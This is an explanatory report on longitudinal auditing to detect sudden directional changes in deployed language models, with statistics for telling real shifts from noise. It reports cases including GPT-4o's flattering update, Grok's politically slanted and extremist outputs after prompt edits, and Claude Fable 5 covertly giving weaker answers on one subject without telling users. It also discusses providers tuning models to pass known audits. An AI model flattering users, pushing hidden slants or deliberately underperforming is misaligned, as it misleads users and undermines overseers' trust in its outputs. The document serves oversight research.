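# Detecting sudden directional change in the behaviour of AI models

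## What behaviour audits measure and how a deployed model can change

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI run their models on their own servers and sell or give away access. Hundreds of millions of people ask these models questions every week, including political, medical and personal ones, so outside researchers test how the models respond. In such a test, called a behaviour audit, the auditor sends a set of questions, scores the answers and reports a property of them, such as accuracy, flattery or political lean.

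Most audits of political or moral leaning are snapshot audits, which measure a model's behaviour on one date or within a few days. Longitudinal monitoring means asking a model the same questions at regular intervals and keeping every answer. Repeated measurement matters because the company that runs a model can alter it at any time, often without changing its name. Some alterations are directional, meaning they consistently move answers in one direction on an issue, person or value, as users of xAI's chatbot Grok saw in 2025. Detecting sudden directional change means noticing such a shift from outside the company, soon after it happens, using little besides the model's answers.

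### How a served model produces an answer

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the first of two broad stages, pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In the second, post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds to people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own, rates them and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

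The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. When someone sends a question, the provider's software assembles a longer text around it. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions. Earlier turns of the conversation may follow, along with documents retrieved by a search tool. The model uses the full text to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Separate filters may block a question before it reaches the model or withhold an answer.

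Picking the token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At temperature 1, the software picks "yes" six times in ten. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same question asked twice within a minute can get two quite different replies.

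Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully remove this variation. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), explains that a server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) gives this as a main reason for using statistical tests, since a person reading the replies can hardly tell chance variation from a real shift.

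### The chatbot and the endpoint

Providers usually offer a model to the public as a chatbot, on a website or in an app. Programmers reach it through an endpoint, a network address to which their software sends requests using an application programming interface (API). Auditors mostly choose the endpoint because it is cheap and easy to automate, but requests sent there may not include the chatbot's instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt and that updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but other chats use versions that it does not publish. An auditor who watched only the endpoint would miss an edit to any of these versions.

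In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chatbot interface. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to both within seconds of each other, using a fresh browser session each time and turning off search and memory where the product allowed it. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API, compared with 94.8% in the chatbots.

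Some gaps are much larger than the average. One benchmark tests for flattery with pairs of stories about a personal dispute, in which the second story reverses who is in the wrong. A flattering model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 72.6% of pairs through the endpoint but in only 44.2% through the chatbot. Wang and colleagues tried to make the endpoint behave like the chatbot by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. For the five systems with such prompts, the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy either. The cause may be routing, hidden processing or the weights themselves, since no outsider can verify that the chatbot and endpoint run the same version.

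An auditor also cannot correct for the difference between the API and the chatbot by subtracting a constant, because its size and direction vary between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user voiced conspiratorial or delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, through the API as in the chatbot, and the chatbot version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. On psychological questionnaires, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports lower hostility through the API for a group of seven models.

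Auditing the chatbot directly also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours, and they warn that providers' terms of service may forbid automated browsing. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that most audits examine either the bare model or the finished product as a black box, and so overlook the components in between.

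### Where a provider can alter behaviour, and how fast

Retraining changes a model most deeply and takes the most preparation, sometimes months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year, each with new post-training. But a provider can release a finished update quickly, and can reverse it quickly if it has kept the old weights. In April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model had become far too flattering. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

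Editing the system prompt is even faster. Before rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its system prompt late on the Sunday night to reduce the worst of the flattery. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the leaked wording before and after the change; the earlier text had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Kröger and Barkett identify the system prompt as the low-effort way to steer a model ideologically, because changing it requires no retraining. An edit can also have effects beyond its purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to limit the length of replies, which the company added to its programming tool on 16 April 2026. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but performance then fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

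Retrieval, filters and default settings are also outside the weights. A provider can change which sources the search tool prioritises or which topics a filter blocks, presumably as quickly as it can edit a prompt. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and on 7 April it reversed the decision after complaints. OpenAI, as Kirgis and colleagues note, uses a router to move sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, and auditors cannot test the router at scale through the API.

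Finally, a provider can replace the model behind a name. Some names are aliases designed to move to newer models. Google switches its "latest" names to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email, while its stable models "usually don't change". Anthropic moves the aliases of its older models to the newest version, typically within a week of release. A pinned identifier is supposed to prevent this by referring to one fixed version. Such identifiers traditionally include a date, though Anthropic dropped the date with its Claude 4.6 generation. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID stays constant for the ID's lifetime. This helps auditors, but the promise covers only the model, and a chatbot's system prompt can still change.

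### A snapshot audit in full: PoliticsBench

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to measure the political values in models' answers without asking for opinions directly, since many models deflect such questions. They wrote 20 role-play scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini. Each scenario has four stages, which press the model increasingly hard to take a side. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the police say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. The model describes what its character thinks and feels. Next, a privacy group asks the character to sue, and the model weighs the competing loyalties. Crime then falls, but the character receives a warning for a minor infraction, and the model must name what is non-negotiable. Finally, the cameras falsely flag the character, the police interrogate the character, and the model explains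 what it is sacrificing and why. At every stage, the model writes private thoughts and a response, which total about 700 words. After the last stage, it steps out of the role and reflects on its choices.

A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judges the text by scoring it from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five that the researchers class as left-leaning (such as egalitarianism) and five as right-leaning (such as deference to authority). Subtracting 10 centres each score on zero. The result is multiplied by the trait's weight, which is positive for left-leaning traits and negative for right-leaning ones. An egalitarianism score of 17 becomes 7, and multiplying by its weight of 1.125 gives +7.875. A tradition score of 3 becomes −7, and multiplying by its weight of −1.125 also gives +7.875, because a lack of traditionalism counts as leaning left. The weights sum to zero and their absolute values sum to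 ten, so the total of the weighted scores runs from −100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left).

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +38.64 | 19.84 |
| DeepSeek | +37.32 | 25.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +29.11 | 8.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +28.43 | 15.82 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | +26.10 | 17.02 |
| Qwen, base | +25.71 | 8.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +24.79 | 12.98 |
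| Grok 4.1 | −7.81 | 30.83 |

Seven of the eight models lean left by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. Grok's scores vary so much between scenarios that its 95% confidence interval runs from −22 to +7. That range includes zero, so the evidence that Grok leans right is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper also reports Grok's score inconsistently, as −22.7 in its text and −7.81 in its tables.

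Khetan and Khetan describe a model's answers as reflecting patterns in human language, and do not claim that the model holds political beliefs. Zero on their scale is the midpoint of ten traits that they chose and weighted, and other researchers could reasonably put it elsewhere. They acknowledge that the judge model itself scores as left-leaning, that it graded its own answers along with the others, and that a scenario's framing may drive its score. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to endpoints, so the results do not describe the chatbots.

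One of their conclusions is stronger than the test supports. Because scores moved little from the first stage to the fourth, they infer that training hard-codes a model's political character and that prompting does not easily change it. But they varied only the pressure within a story and did not rewrite the system prompt, which is what a provider wanting a different lean would try first. The standard deviations measure the spread between scenarios, so they don't show how much a model's score would change if somebody ran the test again next month. Running it again would cost about $50 and take one night of computing.

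### Three properties of a change

If an auditor repeats an audit and the score has changed, the change can be classified in three separate ways. It may be abrupt (a step change from one stable pattern of answers to another) or gradual (drift). It may be directional, shifting answers towards one side, or diffuse, altering them without favouring any side. The provider, or someone inside it, may have intended the effect or caused it by accident. Some of the examples below are real and some are invented.

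| Pace | Pattern | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Directional | Deliberate | Invented: a provider adds a line to the system prompt favouring conservative Christian values, and answers on abortion shift overnight. |
| Abrupt | Directional | Accidental | Real: OpenAI's update of April 2025 tilts GPT-4o towards whatever the user already thinks. |
| Abrupt | Diffuse | Deliberate | Invented: a provider orders shorter answers, and the wording changes on every topic alike. |
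| Abrupt | Diffuse | Accidental | Real: from 26 March to 10 April 2026 a bug in Claude Code discards the model's earlier reasoning, and the tool becomes forgetful and repetitive. |
| Gradual | Directional | Deliberate | Invented: in each of six updates, a provider rewards slightly kinder answers about one party. |
| Gradual | Directional | Accidental | Invented: each update gives users' thumbs-up ratings a little more weight, and the model contradicts people less and less. |

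An auditor can measure how quickly a model's behaviour changes by collecting its answers often enough. Kirgis and colleagues compared their own October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's endpoint with another benchmark's results from August. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one; by October, the ratio had roughly reversed. These results show the direction of the change, but two dates are too few to show whether it happened overnight or over eight weeks. An auditor can also identify direction by scoring which side each answer favours and finding the same movement across many questions.

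A planned edit and a mistake can produce identical answers, so the answers alone may not show the origin of a change. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell a new model version from revised instructions because they cannot change one component at a time. Even OpenAI's accounts of the flattering GPT-4o differ in emphasis. An employee quoted by Willison blamed a system message with unintended effects, while the company later emphasised several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The flattering replies are consistent with both accounts. To establish what someone changed, and whether they meant to, an investigator needs other evidence, such as published prompts, internal records or testimony from the people involved.

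## Why an audit made on one date misses a sudden change

Between February and September 2025, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to explain an abrupt change in the behaviour of a model they were serving. Some changes lasted less than a day, and an audit made two months later would have missed most of them.

### Grok in February, May and July 2025

Elon Musk owns both xAI and the social network X. X users can question Grok by tagging its account, and it often answers in a public post (Czopek, 2025). In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's release, users found a line in its system prompt telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks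 results*). Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. The published accounts do not give the time the line was added, so it is unclear how long it was in place.

The instruction did not fully work. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok's reply included the instruction but still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. After xAI removed the instruction, Jones's fact-checking team asked the question again, and Grok answered "Elon Musk" without qualification.

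On 14 May 2025 Grok began to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with paragraphs about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the person had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss. VentureBeat noted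 that xAI did not name the person or explain exactly what the change was.

The July incident involved two changes within a few days. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI edited Grok's public instructions, telling it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. Users soon complained of a tilt to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and referred to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

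Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated a separate piece of code, which brought outdated instructions back into use. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said it had noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok echoed extremist posts. Before this statement, experts interviewed by Czopek had pointed to Grok's training and instructions in general, including the weekend's edit. Both changes were in effect on 8 July, so answers collected that day cannot be used to separate their effects.

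xAI kept adjusting the prompt after the incident. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters from the *New York Times* later traced the effects. They put 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the data pointed to the left. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it went back to an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

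### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests missed

OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and began to withdraw it four days later. This version had passed several kinds of test beforehand. OpenAI had run it on fixed sets of questions, and the results "generally looked good". A small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people react to them, and they seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour had also tried it by hand, and some felt that it was slightly off. But they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

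The A/B test was also weak because it partly measured how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training for this update. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the preference that helped make the model flattering could also have raised its test score. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so outside auditors had no date to test around.

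The faults that affected Anthropic's Claude in 2025 lasted longer. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Anthropic's staff could not easily tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. More reports in late August led the company to investigate, and it found three separate faults.

The earliest of the three faults began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had far more trouble than others. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. The other two faults began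 in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could drop the most likely next token from the candidates.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write that these bugs went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak. Both facts are correct, but together they make the failure look worse than it was. The fault was at its peak for only one hour, after user reports had prompted an investigation, and it affected fewer than 1% of requests for most of the weeks it went undetected. Anthropic still judged that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". Its tests had missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

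### Cases from 2026

The same difficulty arose again in March and April 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked to Anthropic like broad, inconsistent decline. The company began to investigate in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its employees' use. One bug, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and Anthropic needed over a week to find its cause.

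In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building the most advanced AI systems, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* lists some of the methods, including rewriting the user's prompt and altering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics learned of it from a paragraph in the 319-page document that accompanied the release. Within two days Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Because the limit was present from release, an auditor would have had no earlier answers from the same model to compare.

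Two Grok incidents in 2026 gave less evidence of a change to the model. In March, X investigated racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Such posts can result from a change at the company or from users finding a new way to elicit them. In August, Grok produced gibberish for some users, and xAI blamed a temporary bug, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026).

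### Which changes were directional and which deliberate

| Change | Directional? | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes, in favour of Musk and Trump | Yes, by one employee, according to xAI |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, towards the user's own view | No; OpenAI planned the update but not the flattery |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | Yes, towards one political topic | Yes, by a person whom xAI did not name |
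| Grok, prompt edit of early July 2025 | Yes, mainly to the right | Yes, and xAI published the wording |
| Grok, 7–8 July 2025 | Yes, towards extremist views in users' posts | No, according to xAI |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | No | Partly; Anthropic chose faster and shorter answers but did not expect the full loss of quality |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Only in the sense of weaker help on one subject | Yes, as company policy |

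Most entries in the last column rely on the company's own account. The May case also shows that direction can be hard to score. Grok's reply to the baseball question called the genocide claim "highly debated", gave the arguments of those who believe it, and added that South African courts had called it "imagined". A scorer who looked only at which side the text favoured might have placed the reply near the middle and missed the bias, which was in raising the subject at all.

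### Timing and reversal

Suppose an auditor tests a model every *T* days, and a change that could begin at any moment lasts *d* days. If *d* is shorter than *T*, the chance that a test falls within the change is *d*/*T*. Otherwise, a test is certain to fall within it. A yearly audit has a 2/365 chance, or about 0.5%, of falling within a two-day change. Weekly checks raise this to 2/7, or 29%, and daily checks make it certain. The same formula gives the following chances for some of the real cases.

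| Change | Time live | Yearly audit | Weekly checks | Daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, outdated instructions | 16 hours | 0.2% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Code, limit on length | 4 days | 1.1% | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, from first release to full withdrawal | about 5 days | 1.4% | 71% | 100% |
| Claude, routing fault until the first fix | 30 days | 8% | 100% | 100% |

Even a daily check can miss a change as short as Grok's. The outdated instructions were live from about 11 p.m. to 3 p.m. the next day, Pacific time, so an auditor who tested every day at 6 p.m. would have missed them.

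These figures are also upper limits, because they assume that the change reaches every request. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, an auditor sending 200 questions to Sonnet 4 could expect one or two to go to the wrong server. If each request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, there was about a 20% chance that none would be. In the worst hour, the auditor could have expected 32 misrouted questions. GPT-4o's update took two days to reach everyone, so an auditor testing early in that period might still have had the old version.

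When a provider undoes a change, later audits no longer show it. Anyone who asked Grok about misinformation in March 2025 would presumably have received the same plain answer as Jones's team. Grok's prompt allowed "politically incorrect" answers on both 7 July and 16 July. If an auditor had tested it on those two dates and found similar results, the audit would have missed the antisemitic posts, the shutdown and the different instructions of 11 July.

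An auditor cannot reliably go back and collect the missing answers. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI removed posts after the July incident. The *New York Times* could approximate Grok's past behaviour only because it had the old prompts. Adding an old prompt does not restore old weights or other code, and the instructions of 7 July came through a separate code path. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, outsiders could study it only through answers they had already saved.

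### Averages and missing questions

Running the same snapshot audit every day would solve most of the timing problem, but Kröger and Barkett doubt that it would be enough. Researchers built the established tests of political bias to describe models and compare them with each other, and nobody knows how sensitive these tests are to subtle shifts in a single model. One reason to doubt their sensitivity is that such audits usually report an average.

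Suppose an audit has 200 questions and scores each answer from −1 (fully on one side) to +1 (fully on the other). A provider then changes the model's treatment of one person or issue, and five answers move by a full point in the same direction. The average moves by 5/200, or 0.025. An auditor has to distinguish this shift from the ordinary variation in scores. If each answer's score varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the others, the average of 200 answers has a standard deviation of 0.3/√200, or about 0.021. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.025 shift.

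The same change stands out if the auditor looks at the five questions as a group. The difference between the average of the five answers in one round and the next has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a movement of a full point is more than five times as large. But the auditor must have grouped these questions beforehand, because anyone who searches 200 questions afterwards for the five that moved most will always find some, even if the model hasn't changed.

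Averages can also hide large movements in opposite directions. FlowingData (2025) quotes the *New York Times* result that by 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Suppose that 22 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, each by 0.3 points. Across all 41 answers, the average change would be 0.26 points ignoring direction, but the overall average would move only 0.06 points to the right, so an auditor who published a single average score would report a nearly stable model.

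An audit can't detect a change on a topic it doesn't cover, however its results are analysed. OpenAI missed the flattery for this reason. Some changes to Grok concerned a single question. In one case, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning", after which the answer became "low fertility rates" (WBUR, 2025). A general political questionnaire would probably not include that question. Even a large audit can miss a change on a rare topic. If an auditor had sent Claude Fable 5 a thousand requests that resembled its ordinary traffic, the chance that at least one triggered the hidden limit would have been about 26%.

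Whether an audit catches a change also depends on the kind of conversation it tests. Auditors usually send single questions, and no single question could have revealed the Claude Code bug, which appeared after an hour's pause. In May, an auditor who asked Grok only about politics might have missed how far the problem went, since the clearest sign was an answer about South Africa to a question about baseball. The choice of product can also hide a change. xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions, and the *New York Times* found that this version answered the same 41 questions much more neutrally.

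### Telling a change from noise

An auditor can sometimes test the right topic on the right date and still be unable to interpret the result. For example, a model might score +26 on a political scale in January and +22 in June. Whether a fall of four points is large depends on how much scores vary in months without any known change. If their standard deviation is 3, the difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2, and the fall is unremarkable. If their standard deviation is only 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the fall is nearly six times that.

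Two audits cannot settle this because they provide only one difference, with no information about how large such differences usually are. A snapshot audit's margin of error does not supply this information, because it leaves out variation from day to day and month to month. An auditor who sees the fall to +22 can therefore dismiss a real change as noise or report a change that never happened. Anthropic faced a similar problem in August 2025 and again in March 2026, when it had user complaints and records of its own recent changes but could not at first tell whether the complaints were unusual.

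### The objection that users notice anyway

The limits of an audit made on one date arguably matter little, because people who use a chatbot every day will notice a drastic change without any statistics. The cases support this argument. X users found the February instruction and saw the strange replies in May within hours. Users complained about Grok's tilt to the right before the antisemitic posts appeared. OpenAI decided to withdraw its update after two days of watching early use and feedback. Anthropic said users made it possible to find the Claude Code faults. No company credited an outside audit with discovering any of these changes.

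But these cases became public because someone noticed them, so we cannot tell from them how many changes went unnoticed. In two of them, people learned of the change from what the company had disclosed rather than from the model's ordinary answers. xAI had left the prompt containing the February instruction open to users, and Anthropic itself had disclosed the limit in Claude Fable 5. Without these disclosures, a user who received an evasive answer about Musk, or a weak one about training an AI model, would have had little reason to suspect an instruction behind it. Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could compare them within hours, but most chatbot conversations are private, and a person who receives a slightly different answer cannot see whether others have received it too.

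Kröger and Barkett raise the same objection and give three replies. First, small differences in framing or emphasis can affect readers' judgements without their noticing. Second, chance variation makes a new pattern hard to recognise. Third, nobody can follow a large number of topics by reading answers one at a time. For the first reply, they cite research on framing and human judgement going back to Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, but no test of whether chatbot users can spot a change. That reply is therefore plausible but less well supported than the other two, which are supported by Anthropic's experience. Its users noticed that something was wrong in August 2025, but their reports pointed to no single cause, and the company took weeks to recognise them as more than the usual complaints.

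## Choosing the questions and measuring ordinary variation

Outsiders cannot go back for missing answers, so an auditor has to decide in advance which questions to ask, how often to ask them and what to record. The early answers form the baseline, which the auditor compares with later answers. A probe question is one that the auditor repeats in every round with the same wording.

### What to store

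The full text of every answer is the most important thing to record, because an auditor who keeps only the scores cannot regrade the answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends keeping every reply so that a better scorer can grade it later. Refusals belong in the record too. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts them as results rather than missing data, since a model may refuse some users and answer others.

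| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Wording, language and order of the questions | A reworded question gets a different answer from an unchanged model. |
| System prompt, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting | The auditor mistakes a new default setting for a new opinion. |
| Date and time of each answer | The auditor cannot say when a change began. |
| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias moves to a new model unnoticed. |
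| Product, account, location and memory setting | Personalisation looks like a change to the model. |
| Full answer, including refusals and errors | Nobody can score the old answers by a new method. |

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Where they could, they requested general model names that move to new versions, to follow what users were getting. An auditor with enough money can also send the questions to a pinned identifier. If answers change under the general name but not under the pinned one, a likely explanation is that the general name now points to a new model.

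A chatbot may not reveal its exact version. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked the Claude chatbots every day when their knowledge ended. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026, and its judgements of government policy changed on exactly those days. Models often describe themselves wrongly, but a sudden change in the description is still worth recording.

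### Open questions and forced choices

In a forced-choice question, the model picks from fixed options, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the answers are easy to score and compare. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combines such scales with open questions because acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, can skew scale answers, and open answers are closer to ordinary use.

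Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is asked, can make a model's political direction appear to change when it hasn't. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. Agreement counts as right-wing for 36 of them and as left-wing for 20, so if an update made a model slightly more agreeable overall, its score would move to the right. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against this by asking each question in two opposite forms. For example, it asks whether men and women should have the same rights and also whether men should have more. A model that answers yes to both is agreeing with the wording.

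Researchers disagree about how much question format matters. *GYROval* (2026) summarises one study in which multiple-choice answers looked almost random after correction for the order and labels of the options, and another that found fairly consistent views across formats. An auditor should therefore never switch formats partway through a series. Open questions suit this task better because they can reveal that a model has changed its emphasis, or raised a subject nobody mentioned, even if it would still tick the same option. They take more work, since someone has to score which side each answer favours. An auditor can also add a few forced-choice pairs with little extra work.

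The language of the questions must also stay fixed. According to *Clash of Languages* (2026), the language of a question explains five times as much of the systematic variation in open-ended answers as the choice of model does. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that wording, language and answer format can all change a model's measured political position.

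### Topics, control questions and secrecy

Cen and colleagues wrote 573 election questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of more than 12,000 queries. They spent about $33,500 and used another $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. Such a broad set is more likely to include the topic that a provider changes. But each query produces one answer a day, so the auditor learns little about how much the answers to any single question ordinarily vary. With a narrow set, the auditor can collect many answers per question and detect smaller changes, but will miss everything outside its topics. A reasonable compromise is about a dozen topics that somebody might have a motive to alter, including the provider's owner, its competitors, and contested political issues.

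News can also change answers, especially when a chatbot searches the web. Cen and colleagues therefore separated 158 questions whose answers should stay stable, such as those about a candidate's voting record before 2024, from 415 that events might affect, such as those about a candidate's controversies. A change in the answers to the stable questions is better evidence that the model has changed. When Joe Biden left the race in July 2024, they added questions about Kamala Harris and kept the old ones about Biden to keep the series unbroken.

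Politically neutral control questions help show how widely a change reaches. Cen and colleagues used 32, taken from tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. If answers about immigration and arithmetic change in the same week, the provider has probably altered something general, such as the model version. If only the answers about immigration change, a targeted change becomes more likely. As a different kind of control, Timoneda asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six systems tested adapted their answer to the user's taste. Questions of taste can reveal a general rise in flattery, such as GPT-4o's in April 2025, that might not show up in answers about arithmetic.

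The auditor should also keep some probe questions private. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and removed what those searches would find. A company that knows the test may need to change very little to pass it. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 yes-or-no decisions about two groups of equal size, changing two decisions hides a gap of one percentage point. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adds that manipulation is easier when the company sees all the questions before answering any.

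Publishing some of the questions lets other people check the method. If answers to the published questions then stay stable while answers to private questions on the same topic shift, the provider may have tuned the model to the published set. The private questions are only partly secret, because the provider's servers receive every question and identical messages sent every week are easy to spot.

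### The running example and the smallest change it can detect

Suppose an auditor monitors one chatbot on 12 topics, ten contested and two neutral controls. Each topic has 10 questions, and every week the auditor collects 20 answers to each question, each in a fresh chat. A round contains 12 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours, and at that rate a round would take 48 hours.

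Take one topic, with 200 answers a round, and suppose that half of them favour one side. If the answers are independent, the difference between two rounds has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A statistical test has 80% power for a change of a given size if it detects such a change 80% of the time. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, 80% power requires a change of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. The auditor would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a move from 50% to 64%. Changes are hardest to detect when the starting point is 50%. If only 10% of answers had favoured that side, a rise of about 10 points would be enough.

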